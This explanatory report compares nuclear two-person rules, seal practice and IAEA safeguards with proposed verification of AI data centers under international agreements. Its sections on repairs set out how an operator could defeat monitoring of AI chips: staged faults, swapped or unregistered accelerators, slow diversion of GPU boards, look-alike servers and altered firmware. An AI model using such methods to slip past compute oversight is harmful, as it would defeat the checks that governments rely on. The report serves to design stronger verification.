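# Escorted maintenance, two-person rules and re-verification after part swaps in monitored facilities

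## What has to happen when a sealed facility is opened for repair

Some facilities are kept locked, sealed or under camera so that outsiders can rely on what they contain. Governments guard nuclear weapons this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, seals and films stores of plutonium and enriched uranium to confirm that states are not diverting the material to bombs. Researchers have proposed similar monitoring for the data centers that train and run large AI systems, so that governments could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. In the regime they consider technically sufficient, every AI chip is in a monitored facility and inspectors have continuing physical access to it, at least at first.

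When equipment in a sealed facility breaks, a technician has to open what everyone had agreed to keep shut. For the minutes or hours it stays open, an outside party's confidence depends on what happens around it. Nuclear inspectors have had since 1962, when the IAEA carried out its first field inspection, to work on this problem. It is harder in an AI data center, because technicians there open servers every day.

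The operator runs the facility and employs those technicians. The verifier is an outside party, such as an inspectorate or another government, that must be able to trust the state of the facility. Because the verifier cannot always be present, it relies on containment and surveillance, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Containment means the walls, containers and lids that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means observation by an inspector or by a recording device such as a camera. Both help preserve continuity of knowledge, meaning the verifier's unbroken grounds for believing that what it checked has not changed since.

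A seal is a uniquely identified device that shows whether someone has opened a closure but does not stop them from opening it. The IAEA uses single-use passive seals, which carry a number and distinctive markings on the body, and active seals, which use a battery-powered circuit to monitor a loop of cable and log each opening and closing. A seal log records each seal's number and location, when and why someone applied or removed it, and who witnessed this. IAEA inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, since someone could replace a box's back panel and leave the seal intact.

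Opening a sealed facility for repair deliberately breaks continuity of knowledge, so the verifier must check the monitored item again, fully or in part. This re-verification is expensive enough that the IAEA counts avoiding it among the main uses of seals and cameras.

### One repair in a server hall

The hall in this example is hypothetical, but the service steps come from manufacturers' instructions. Suppose something in one server fails after the verifier has recorded the serial number of every accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU), looked inside the servers and sealed each enclosure.

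The fault shows up on the operator's systems. For its DGX GB200 system, NVIDIA (2025) directs technicians to an amber light on a failed power supply, and to a health command or an event log for a failed drive. The verifier doesn't see these signs directly, so a dishonest operator can invent or cause a fault to justify opening a particular server at a convenient moment. The IAEA expects the facility to report by the fastest means available when someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, so it depends on the facility's account in those cases too.

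Next the operator drains the server, which means moving its running work elsewhere, and cuts the power. Some repairs skip this, because a technician can pull one failed power supply from a live GB200 system as long as at least four power shelves are healthy. When a shutdown is necessary, the power button is not enough. NVIDIA warns that it leaves standby power running, which only unplugging the cord removes. The shutdown matters to the verifier because a drained server drops out of the record of declared work, so any computing it does while reported idle goes uncounted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers a related situation. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors in the room or another approved mechanism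 must continually confirm that they stay off.

When someone breaks the seal and opens the enclosure, how much of the machine is exposed depends on the part being replaced. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU complex*, a service page for a server built around NVIDIA accelerators, requires two people and a lifting device that can hold 181 kg. To reach the GPU board, the technician must remove every power supply, every front fan and the front drives, then pull out the whole GPU shuttle and set it on the lift. Some repairs therefore already require two people because of the weight. While the machine is apart, a dishonest technician could fit an unlisted network card, copy a drive, or blind a sensor that the verifier had installed.

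Swapping a part changes the verifier's inventory, sometimes by more than the faulty part alone. Dell's replacement board for NVIDIA's older A100 accelerators comes with eight new GPUs attached, and Dell instructs the technician not to remove any, so replacing one bad board removes eight serial numbers from the inventory and adds eight others. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* also lists network cards, memory and boot drives as serviceable parts. NVIDIA's *Motherboard Tray* instructions add the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that holds cryptographic keys and a record of the software with which the machine started. A repair can therefore replace a component needed for remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it started with, and which a verifier might hope to use to check servers from a distance. A cheating operator could also install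 an accelerator that the verifier never registered, or change two parts and log one. NVIDIA requires GB200 customers to use only replacement parts that it supplies, but this rule binds only honest customers and doesn't let the verifier see which parts were delivered.

NVIDIA recommends a stress test after servicing. The standard command exercises the GPUs, processor, memory and storage and takes about 20 minutes. A pass is good evidence that the machine works but almost no evidence that the new part is the declared one, since a tampered accelerator can still compute correctly. Honest repairs also change settings that a remote monitor would watch. The technician may have to update firmware, a new power-shelf controller arrives with a new network address, and whoever replaces a cache drive has to turn disk encryption off before rebuilding the storage array. A verifier who treated every changed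 setting as an alarm would spend most of its time on false alarms.

The failed part then leaves the facility under a return number from the manufacturer. A working accelerator could leave labeled "failed" and end up at an undeclared site, and a drive could carry out model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that all material entering or leaving the data center pass through portals that both sides monitor. A guard at the portal would see the part leave, but would need a way to test it to know whether it had really failed.

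Last, someone closes the enclosure, fixes a new seal and enters its number in the log. Re-verification is easiest just before this, while the enclosure is still open. The verifier can read serial numbers, compare the interior with earlier photographs, or examine the new part. A verifier who seals the enclosure without looking inside will certify whatever changed during the repair, and later checks of that seal will not reveal the change.

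### Who might be cheating

Most of these steps vary with whom the procedure is meant to stop. In nuclear weapons custody, the organisation holding the weapon wants it kept safe, and the threat is one person acting alone, such as a thief, a saboteur or someone who has lost their judgment. The basic rule of two-person control is therefore that nobody is alone with the protected item and that each person present can recognise a wrong act by the other. For a similar purpose, an authorised escort stays with and watches anyone not cleared to be there alone, such as a visiting repairman.

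Sending technicians in pairs makes it less likely that a repair is done with no honest person present. Suppose one technician in a thousand would misbehave given the chance. If supervisors pair technicians at random and the bad ones cannot arrange to work together, both members of a pair will be bad about one time in a million. The benefit also depends on whether an honest partner would notice what the other one does, which is an empirical question.

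AI developers also have a trusted-operator problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI developers from very capable attackers, borrows construction rules from the US standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Which rules apply depends on whether the threat is only theft of model weights and cryptographic keys or also includes sabotage and theft of research secrets. In both cases the developer is the victim, and its own guards and paired technicians are there to protect it.

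Safeguards start from the suspicion that the facility's management, or the state behind it, may be cheating. The IAEA's list of concealment methods therefore includes tampering with seals and cameras, falsifying records, borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection, substituting dummy fuel assemblies for real ones, and obstructing inspectors' access. An organisation can order its staff to do these things, most of which would be difficult for a lone thief.

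Two technicians who work for the same employer are no check on each other if the employer itself wants to cheat. Management that wants an undeclared accelerator fitted can give the job to both of them. The one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies, and the risk equals the probability that management is dishonest, however many technicians are assigned.

A recent export-control case illustrates coordinated deception with AI hardware. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. They allege that the group kept thousands of dummy servers in Southeast Asia to satisfy inspectors after the real ones had gone. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera footage of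 workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from genuine servers to the dummies. One defendant, a contractor, later pleaded guilty to four counts. According to the indictment, as summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, he helped stage dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. Super Micro is not a defendant and called the conduct a breach of its policies. The case involved a warehouse rather than a repair, but it is relevant to repairs because reading the stickers would not have exposed the fraud, and a second warehouse worker could have taken part in it.

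Either of two technicians ordered to fake a repair could report the order, and the operator would have to worry about that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programs and staff interviews as two of its six layers of verification. It also rates the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A false repair needs very few accomplices, and the operator picks them. The manufacturer's engineer, if the job calls for one, works for another company, but that company sells to the operator.

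At least one member of the pair must answer to the verifier, who appoints, pays and instructs that person and receives their report directly. This inspector need not do the repair, but the definition of two-person control requires them to be able to recognise a wrong act. For a GPU server, they must therefore know what the inside should look like.

An instrument can take the inspector's place if the verifier can trust its data. Because ordinary security cameras belong to the operator, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it more likely that international inspectors would install their own, aimed at the chips. The IAEA also requires authentication, which is assurance that data are genuine and come from a particular device, and has its equipment examined for vulnerabilities before authorising it. It shares some devices with operators, under written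 arrangements that protect the independence of its conclusions. In some plants, automated systems compare the events an operator declares with those the IAEA's instruments record. When the two agree, the operator is notified that it may take an irreversible step, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. A similar procedure could be used for closing a repaired server.

In a halfway arrangement described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), facility staff carry a camera through the data center while a remote auditor gives them instructions, such as to open a particular server and show its chips. The instructions are unpredictable, which makes the footage hard to fake. These video walkthroughs are meant to establish where chips are, and an auditor who connects after a repair sees only the finished result.

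Operators also have reason to be wary of a verifier's inspector, who might be a spy. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and the draft superintelligence treaty allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors at more sensitive sites. In practice, one of the operator's employees would probably watch the inspector while the inspector watches the operator's technician.

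### Two tests for any procedure

Whether a procedure of this kind would do for an AI data center comes down to throughput and exposure.

The procedure needs enough throughput to handle the number of repairs. If a site has *N* servers, each with *r* service events a year (occasions when a technician physically opens or alters monitored equipment), and each event takes *h* hours of an inspector's time, the verifier needs *N* × *r* × *h* inspector-hours a year. With fewer, broken machines wait idle or people start to skip checks. Failure records can supply *r*, while *h* depends on the procedure chosen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring.

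Exposure is how much a cheater could change undetected during the repairs. Nuclear safeguards have figures for estimating this. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates conversion time, the time needed to turn material into bomb components, at about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. Its planners can then set a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

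AI has no agreed equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten use a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, but do not set its level. They report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, and may miss smaller ones. Stocking a hidden site of that size through false repairs would take about 1,250 boards of eight accelerators each. An operator diverting one board a day would need nearly three and a half years, while one diverting a board a day from each of ten halls would need about four months. The IAEA calls taking material in small amounts that add up "protracted diversion", and a steady flow of broken parts is good cover for it.

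A technician who loads different firmware or disables a sensor is harder to catch by counting parts, because nothing leaves the server. A single change like that might hide months of computing.

Full inspection of every opened server keeps exposure low but takes the most hours. Inspectors could instead examine a random sample of chips, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests for finding tampered ones, and accept that some openings go unexamined. The server is already out of production during the manufacturer's 20-minute stress test, so any check that fits within that time adds no downtime for the operator.

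## Two-person control and escorts in nuclear weapons custody: the written rules

The US Air Force calls two-person control the Two-Person Concept and publishes the rules for it in chapter 5 of Air Force Instruction (AFI) 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). "Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control combined.

The rules are older than that instruction. The U.S. Air Force first issued them in this series as AFI 91-104, which took over the contents of an earlier regulation. The 2013 version, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), was eight pages long. In March 2020 the Air Force merged AFI 91-104 into AFI 91-101, along with a separate instruction on critical components. Critical components are parts of a weapon system, such as coding devices and missile guidance sets, that need special protection because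 tampering with one could weaken control of the weapon. The Air Force's European command has since added its own steps, most recently in March 2024. Some of these apply to bases where American units hold weapons for allied aircraft. The U.S. Air Force (2024) safety rules for long-term storage, issued in December, still cite AFI 91-101 as a standard to meet.

Most of the wording stayed the same in the move, but the statement of purpose changed. In 2013 the concept was "designed to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". Since 2020 the aim has been to "minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual" to do so. The newer, weaker claim is more realistic, because two people can still collude or both miss the same mistake.

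### Who may form a team

The concept applies in no-lone zones, which are areas where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorised. Their supervisor must verify that each of them

- holds a current certificate of personal reliability
- knows the surety requirements of the task
- can "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure"
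- has completed surety training
- has a designation for that particular task.

The 2013 instruction had the same five conditions without the commander's authorisation or the supervisor's check.

The certificate comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, described in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). An official certifies only people who have demonstrated reliability, and their evaluation continues for as long as they hold the post. Medical staff review their health records, and military members take a drug test every calendar year. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) adds that "controlled" posts require a Secret clearance and "critical" posts a Top Secret clearance. Holders of some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. According to The President and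 the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, investigators recheck each person's background every five years.

Vetting adds to the benefit of random pairing. If careful selection halves the share of people who would misbehave, the chance that both members of a pair would do so falls to a quarter of what it was. That gain depends on knowing the people well, and the program relies on "frequent and consistent" observation by the certifying official and others. An outside verifier cannot observe an AI data center's technicians, who may work for several contractors, as closely as a commander who can watch airmen every day.

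Two people who hold only interim certificates cannot form a team. Even a certified person cannot join a team that might get access to a weapon if they have received the Energy Department's "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways to bypass a weapon's protections and detonate it without authority. This knowledge might help them recognise sabotage, but it would also help them commit it. An operator could raise the same objection to a verifier's inspector, since anyone who can spot tampering inside a server has a good idea of how to do it.

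People who control entry to a no-lone zone must also follow the two-person concept, and they cannot count as the second person for someone inside. At allied bases, foreign nationals may join a team if their government runs an equivalent reliability program.

### Violations and permitted departures

A violation occurs when someone alone in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. Nobody has to show that the person touched anything. Anyone who detects such an opportunity must report it. In 2013 the Air Force warned that military personnel who ignored the central provisions would violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

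Because the test is whether someone had an opportunity to do something wrong, some lapses are not violations. In a team of more than two, one person may go out of sight in a place that gives no access to the protected item, such as a lavatory, the Air Force's own example. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody could have done anything wrong during it. One member may also be briefly out of sight when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. This last exception would be awkward in a server hall, where a technician reaching into a deep chassis hides the work from anyone standing behind.

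In Europe, reports of violations go through the command post to the wing commander, who must ensure a prompt investigation. A two-person team then finds out whether anyone committed an unauthorised act, inspects the critical components involved, verifies their status and restores the integrity of the system. This procedure is in effect a re-verification, and it includes any visual and functional checks the Air Force has established for the components.

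Units may depart from the two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, weapon system or critical component. War plan exercises do not qualify. The 2020 text also requires the unit to report the event to the wing's weapons safety office. A data center would need a similar exception for fires and coolant leaks, and a verifier would have to assume that each use broke continuity of knowledge.

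The current instruction also has an exception, absent in 2013, for maintenance at a missile launch control center. Maintainers first remove every critical component. One qualified person may then monitor a door to the site alone, provided that two combination locks secure the entrance. The remaining precautions depend on what that person knows:

- If the monitor knows one combination, the maintenance team keeps the other and fastens a numbered wire-loop seal, supplied by the National Security Agency, to the door. The team confirms the number with someone off site when it applies the seal and again when it deliberately breaks it. It receives seals daily and may not keep unused ones at the site.
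- If the monitor knows neither combination, the team splits the two among its members, and no member may know both.

The Air Force doesn't require a second person here because it has removed what that person would guard. The same approach would save a data center a good deal of labour on jobs such as cooling repairs, if staff could move the accelerators out or lock them away beforehand, but it is less useful when the accelerator itself has failed.

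### Escorts and the meaning of "access"

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets the rule for all the services. At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with components that each service designates, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must understand the applicable safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. The equivalent rule in the department's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) covered weapons but not components. Both versions also limit the number of people present to the minimum that the work requires, so a unit cannot make up for doubtful supervision by adding people.

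Under the manual, everyone with physical access to a weapon must have reliability certification. Access means close physical or electrical proximity that gives someone the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon. The manual gives the example of a person near a weapon, who would not have access if an escort or guard accompanied either the person or the weapon. The Department of Defense (1996) gave the same example in the manual's predecessor. An uncertified electrician who visits once a year to fix the lights can therefore stand within reach of a warhead without formally having access to it, provided an escort or guard is present.

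This definition requires trust in the escort instead of the visitor. If the escort is distracted or does not understand the work, the electrician has the opportunity, however the visit is classified on paper.

The Air Force is stricter than the department's example. It lets an unqualified person into a no-lone zone only for a specific task and with a two-person team as escort. Since 2020, the escorts "must" be capable of detecting incorrect acts, where the 2013 instruction had "should". An hour's work by one outside repairman therefore takes at least three person-hours. At a data center, the same rule would require a two-person escort for every engineer a server manufacturer sent to work on a machine.

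In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued a new version of its overall policy, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The policy's definition of access leaves out the escort example. A separate definition of authorised access covers close physical proximity obtained "through proper control measures" to carry out a specific authorised mission. Being in the exclusion area around a weapon without positive control and preventive measures counts as unauthorised access. Existing manuals stay in force until the department replaces them, so the new policy did not by itself withdraw the escort example.

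The new policy also widened one of the department's four basic surety standards, which now requires measures against unauthorised access "by physical or digital means". In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. Digital means include hardware, firmware and software that give logical access to a system. An escort watching a technician's hands cannot tell what a laptop is sending through a maintenance port. Since server technicians routinely run diagnostics and load firmware, escorting them would require recording their commands as well as watching them.

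### Seals, records and lost control

The Air Force gives units two ways to protect a critical component in storage. One is to keep it in an approved concrete vault or container inside a no-lone zone. Two locks secure each entrance, and no one person can open both. Motion and door detectors cover every opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) and report to a remote post that is always staffed.

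The other way is a tamper detection indicator, which shows whether someone has activated the component or reached its interior. The evidence must be visible to the naked eye or detectable with special equipment. A component with an approved indicator needs neither the vault nor the no-lone zone. Because indicators replace the locks, the alarms and the second person, the Air Force requires certification before units use them.

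Crews also fasten wire seals to certain switches, covers, handles and levers. One kind is made of soft material that a crimping tool stamps with a distinctive mark. The other locks itself irreversibly and carries a serial number, and its colour shows whether it is for operations or training. The Air Force allows wire seals only in no-lone zones, where they add to two-person control but do not replace it.

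In 2013 the Air Force required that the people who store and account for seals not install them, to make it harder for someone who breaks a seal to replace it unnoticed. It also required that only two-person teams install seals and check that they remain intact. The European command still separates storage from installation. Its storekeepers count the seals and stamping dies on any day someone opens the store, and otherwise monthly, and keep the inventory records for a year.

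When a crew applies a seal, it enters the seal's serial number or the crew's identifier in the aircraft's maintenance forms, with the crew chief's signature, the date and the time. When someone removes the seal, the crew strikes out the entry and makes the seal's markings unreadable. Because the seal record is part of the ordinary repair record, an investigator can match each removal to the job that required it. This practice would be worth copying in a data center, where a verifier could compare the seal log with the operator's repair tickets.

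If a seal breaks during authorised handling, or a two-person team otherwise witnesses the break, the crew replaces it and files no mishap report. If someone finds a seal broken for no known reason, the unit must have the weapons safety manager investigate and must keep control of the system until the matter is settled. The unit may reseal the system only after checking its integrity. In Europe, a two-person team guards the item in the meantime. The crew searches the aircraft again, inspects the weapons and release equipment, and reviews the loading procedures.

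The rules are lenient about witnessed seal breaks only because the witnesses can vouch for what happened. If both witnesses work for an operator that may be cheating, a verifier would have to treat the seal as if someone had found it already broken.

A critical component that a unit has stored improperly loses its certification unless the investigation "positively" rules out tampering, so finding no sign of tampering is not enough. It also loses its certification if someone connects it to equipment that the Air Force has not certified. More generally, the department's manual requires procedures, equipment, software and facilities to be recertified after any significant modification, meaning one that could degrade nuclear surety, before anyone uses them with an operational weapon.

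### One repair, from authorisation to return to service

Suppose a fighter at a European base is carrying a nuclear bomb when the aircraft's built-in test system reports a fault in a critical component of its nuclear release system. The component is behind a sealed cover. The case is invented, but the steps follow AFI 91-101 and its European supplement.

The crew stops work and tries above all to keep stray power or control signals from reaching the bomb. The engineering office responsible for the aircraft decides in advance which faults are critical, and mechanics must treat any ambiguous reading as critical. They therefore isolate the bomb before looking for the cause, either by unloading it or by disconnecting its signal lines and making the release system mechanically safe.

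Mechanics do the repair under the authority of a published procedure. They must perform the steps that protect surety exactly as written and, apart from some common items, may use only equipment on the Air Force's Master Nuclear Certification List. If the procedures do not cover the fault, the unit must consult higher offices. Any weapon the fault could have affected stays out of service until those offices give permission.

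The supervisor checks that the team members qualify and briefs them on the boundaries of the no-lone zone, the location of critical components and how to report violations. A manufacturer's specialist without certification may help only if the team escorts them. Team members check the nearby seals, remove the seal on the cover, strike out its entry and destroy its mark.

Units cover the label of a component that is not certified, so the replacement comes out of storage with its label showing. The team checks that any tamper indicator is intact and fits the part. If one member starts to do something wrong, the other must stop it at once and report it. The old component also stays protected until the unit has locked it away or formally decertified it.

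Because the repair replaced a part of the nuclear system, the unit must recertify the aircraft by testing that the system works and is safe. It would not have to recertify the aircraft after adjusting a bomb rack outside that system. After recertification, the crew can load the bomb, repeat the electrical and mechanical checks, apply a new seal, verify it immediately and record it in the forms. Two-person control continues until other authorised people take over or the team has secured the aircraft.

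If nobody can find the cause of a fault, the unit needs permission from its major command to put the aircraft back into service. There must also be no substitute aircraft available, the fault must be confined to weapon positions that stay empty, and an officer at least as senior as the maintenance group commander must approve the loading.

Two features of this sequence would carry over to AI data centers. First, the amount of re-verification depends on what the repair touched. A verifier could likewise accept a new power supply after a brief look and reserve full checks for accelerators and network cards, provided that the technician could reach the power supply without exposing the other parts. Second, confidence in the new component comes from the locks, seals and pairs of people that protected it before installation, since the final tests, like NVIDIA's stress test, show only that it works.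 A replacement accelerator that has passed through a manufacturer, a shipper and the operator's stockroom has not been protected in this way.

### What the rules take for granted

These procedures suit a small number of valuable items. Two-person control of a critical component may last from when it is made until it is destroyed. The Air Force can do this for missile guidance sets, but doing it for every part in a large server hall would be much harder.

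The rules also assume that most work can wait. For some changes to warhead maintenance, the responsible command must notify the Air Force's safety office at least 180 days before the scheduled work. A unit with an unexplained fault can leave an aircraft on the ground while engineers confer, and the rule about substitutes implies that there is often another aircraft to use. Data center operators could likewise leave failed servers off and sealed, then repair them in batches under supervision, but the accelerators in those servers would sit idle until then.

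The most important assumption in the rules is that the organisation itself is loyal. A violation report in Europe goes to the commander of the wing where the violation happened. If investigators of a broken seal there conclude that someone broke two-person control, two people conduct a formal investigation, and one of them is an expert from the squadron that owns the weapons. Each military department inspects its own nuclear units at least every 24 months. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency observes some of those inspections, but it is also part of the Defense Department.

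The arrangement at allied bases most closely resembles that between an operator and a verifier. Host-country personnel may remove seals and run the local seal program, but an American load monitor makes sure that they strike each removed seal from the record. American monitors also inspect the program every month, checking the inventory and the records of who received which seals. When an allied pilot is the only person with authority to vouch for people entering, a member of the American custody force must stay in the exclusion area. The United States does not rely on the host country's seal records alone, even though the two governments are allies and American inspectors are permanently on site.

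Crews have broken these rules, and the text alone does not show how often a second person would have noticed a violation. The Defense Department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and the manual says its measures "do not provide absolute assurance". The department also requires yearly reports on how many people lose their reliability certificates, and its 2024 policy gives the services 24 hours to notify a senior official of any unsatisfactory inspection. Those requirements show that it expects some people and units to fall short.

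## Breaking and replacing seals under nuclear safeguards: inspection practice

At the allied air bases, American monitors are on site when host-country crews remove seals. IAEA inspectors visit most facilities only from time to time and may suspect the operators themselves. The inspectors need seals and procedures that still provide useful information after an operator has opened a closure in their absence.

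In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of just over two each. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on such work in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or an average of about 38 people in the field each day. Between visits, the IAEA relies on its instruments and what operators tell it.

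### When an operator has to break a seal

The IAEA's guide for states and facility operators (2014) gives the example of a water leak behind a sealed closure. Staff may have to break the seal to reach the leak before it causes electrical damage, without waiting for an inspector to arrive. The IAEA recommends that each facility prepare a notification procedure for both deliberate and accidental damage to seals. One email can notify the IAEA and the national safeguards authority at the same time.

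When the work is foreseeable, the state and the IAEA can agree that the operator may remove certain seals after giving notice. The IAEA also asks operators for their outage and maintenance schedules, especially for cranes and fuel-handling machines, and tries to plan its visits to disturb the work as little as possible. Depending on the facility, the operator may send this information once a year or every day.

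An inspector who attends the opening can check and remove the old seal, then fit a new one when the work is finished. If the operator removes the seal alone, an inspector collects the pieces at a later visit. Inspectors may acknowledge receipt of removed seals, but the IAEA does not authorise them to sign meeting minutes or announce conclusions on the spot. It issues its findings after analysing all the information. A data center could not leave a server switched off after each repair while it waited for such findings. A verifier would have to let its on-site staff approve the closing of an enclosure, or leave the decision to automated matching of the kind the IAEA uses before an operator welds a spent-fuel canister shut.

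Each seal removal should appear in both the operator's and the IAEA's records. Some operators keep a diagram of every IAEA seal in the plant, which makes it easy to see where seals have been replaced. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and with the evidence from their own seals and cameras. Any inconsistency is a "discrepancy", and one involving at least a significant quantity of nuclear material becomes a possible anomaly. Since the cause may be innocent, inspectors first recheck the records, seals and items, and try to resolve the discrepancy before they leave. If they can't, some of the material may have to stay under IAEA seal while the agency investigates.

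If a repair ticket in a data center describes a ten-minute power-supply swap but the seal shows that the enclosure was open for three hours, the verifier has reason to ask about the discrepancy, even if every accelerator is still there.

At facilities where stocks change frequently, such as fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA and the operator can set up an electronic mailbox. The operator submits stock changes, production schedules and shipping dates in near real time, and the IAEA authenticates them with time stamps and digital signatures. The operator then keeps material in place for an agreed "retention period" so that an inspector can arrive at short notice and compare what is there with the latest submission. This can make inspections fewer and shorter.

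Server repairs would suit such a scheme. The operator would post every planned opening in the mailbox and keep failed parts in a locked store for, say, two days, and the verifier would check a random share of the parts. The operator would have to declare each repair before learning whether an inspector was coming, so it could not save false repairs for days without an inspection. It could still cancel a repair when an inspector arrived, so the verifier should count cancellations.

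### What a seal tells an inspector who was away

IAEA inspectors have used one basic design of metal seal since the 1960s. *Small device, big effect* (Wagman) describes it as a copper and brass cap that snaps onto a base. A multi-strand wire runs around the item and ends inside the cap, and both halves carry unique markings on their inner surfaces. To check the seal, an inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes the seal and wire back to headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals of all kinds in 2021. A single AI site with one seal on each of 10,000 servers would have more than half that number.

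If the metal seal is intact and genuine and the container is sound, the inspector can conclude that nobody has opened the closure since the last visit. The inspector can do so only after IAEA staff in Vienna have examined the seal. If the operator has cut the wire since that visit, the markings can still identify the seal, but they do not reveal when the operator cut the wire or how long the container stood open.

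With the newer field verifiable passive seal, the inspector gets the same kind of result immediately. The seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares new ones with them on the next visit, using a special reader. The IAEA produced it first for pilot use, planned to expand deployment from 2023, and intends it to replace the metal seal eventually. For a server, the faster result would matter most just before a repair, because an inspector with a reader could find out whether the old seal was genuine before the technician disturbed anything. With the metal seal, the result would arrive after the technician had changed the part and closed the server again.

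Electronic seals are active seals that log each opening and closing, and they are the only one of the three types designed for repeated use. The IAEA has used models such as VACOSS and EOSS. Cryptography protects the seal's identity and data, and in some installations the IAEA can read the seal remotely. An absent inspector can therefore establish how many times the closure was opened, when and for how long, but not what anyone did inside.

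Seals go through the same security review as the IAEA's other equipment, sometimes with outside experts.

Operators sometimes have to drill holes in a container to attach a seal, which is slow and can affect the container's certification. The IAEA therefore advises them to consider sealing when they design or choose the container. Similarly, a verifier who wants to wire server enclosures shut would do better to agree on the attachment points with the manufacturer before delivery.

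### Letting the operator remove the seal

Letting operators handle seals themselves allows work to continue when no inspector is available and saves the IAEA a trip. For example, an inspector might check a cask of nuclear material at one plant and close it with an electronic seal. A second plant receives the cask and removes the seal, and an inspector arrives there some days later. For the removal to be acceptable, the seal's record should show one closing and one opening, both at the declared times, with nothing in between. The inspector must also examine the cask itself.

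These checks cover the journey but not the days between the opening and the inspector's arrival, when a camera has to watch the cask. The receiving plant could try to defeat this surveillance with a look-alike cask. Staff would open the look-alike in view of the camera while colleagues opened the real cask elsewhere. The seal would record a genuine opening at the declared time, and the pictures would seem to confirm it.

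One remedy is to link the seal to the camera, so that the seal's identity and times appear on the recorded pictures, and to design the link so that only a seal within the camera's view can use it. The operator's staff must then connect the seal properly and be able to tell that the connection has worked, and both sides need to agree beforehand on what a failed connection would mean. The other remedy is for the inspector to attach a second seal that serves only as a label identifying the cask. The operator then has less to do, only removing the ordinary seal and leaving the cask in view.

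Operators could also apply seals, and the conditions then depend on whether an inspector has already checked the contents.

| Arrangement | What has to cover the inspector's absence | What the inspector does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector seals, operator opens | The seal until the opening, then a camera | Reads the seal's record, examines the container, and measures the contents if necessary |
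| Operator seals before an inspector has checked the contents | The seal, then a camera if the container stays full after the seal comes off | Confirms that the operator applied the seal correctly before anyone removes it, then checks the contents |
| Inspector checks the contents, operator seals later | A camera from the check until the sealing, then the seal | Confirms that the operator applied the seal correctly before anyone removes it |

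A server repair combines the first and second arrangements. The operator opens the verifier's seal, installs a part that no inspector has seen, and reseals the enclosure. The verifier would need pictures of the whole repair and a visit before the next opening, because no one can confirm how the operator attached the new seal after it has been removed. If the same server failed twice in a week, the second repair would have to wait for that visit.

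A look-alike would also be easier to arrange in a server hall than at a nuclear plant, because a large hall holds thousands of identical machines and the operator owns spares. Sealing each chassis to its rack would help. The IAEA sometimes seals a movable container to an immovable object, mainly so that inspectors don't have to lift it to check the underside. But the GPU shuttle comes out of the chassis when a technician replaces a board, so the shuttle would need its own label.

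A failure in one of these arrangements might be the fault of either plant, the carrier, the equipment or the inspector. An electronic seal and a camera can narrow down when it happened. Inspectors may then need to recheck only the stores that someone could have used to hide a loss at that time. In a data center, this could mean rechecking one rack instead of the whole hall.

### When the camera is blocked

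An electronic seal shows when a container was open, and a camera shows what happened around it. The IAEA normally uses two such methods together if the material would be hard to measure again.

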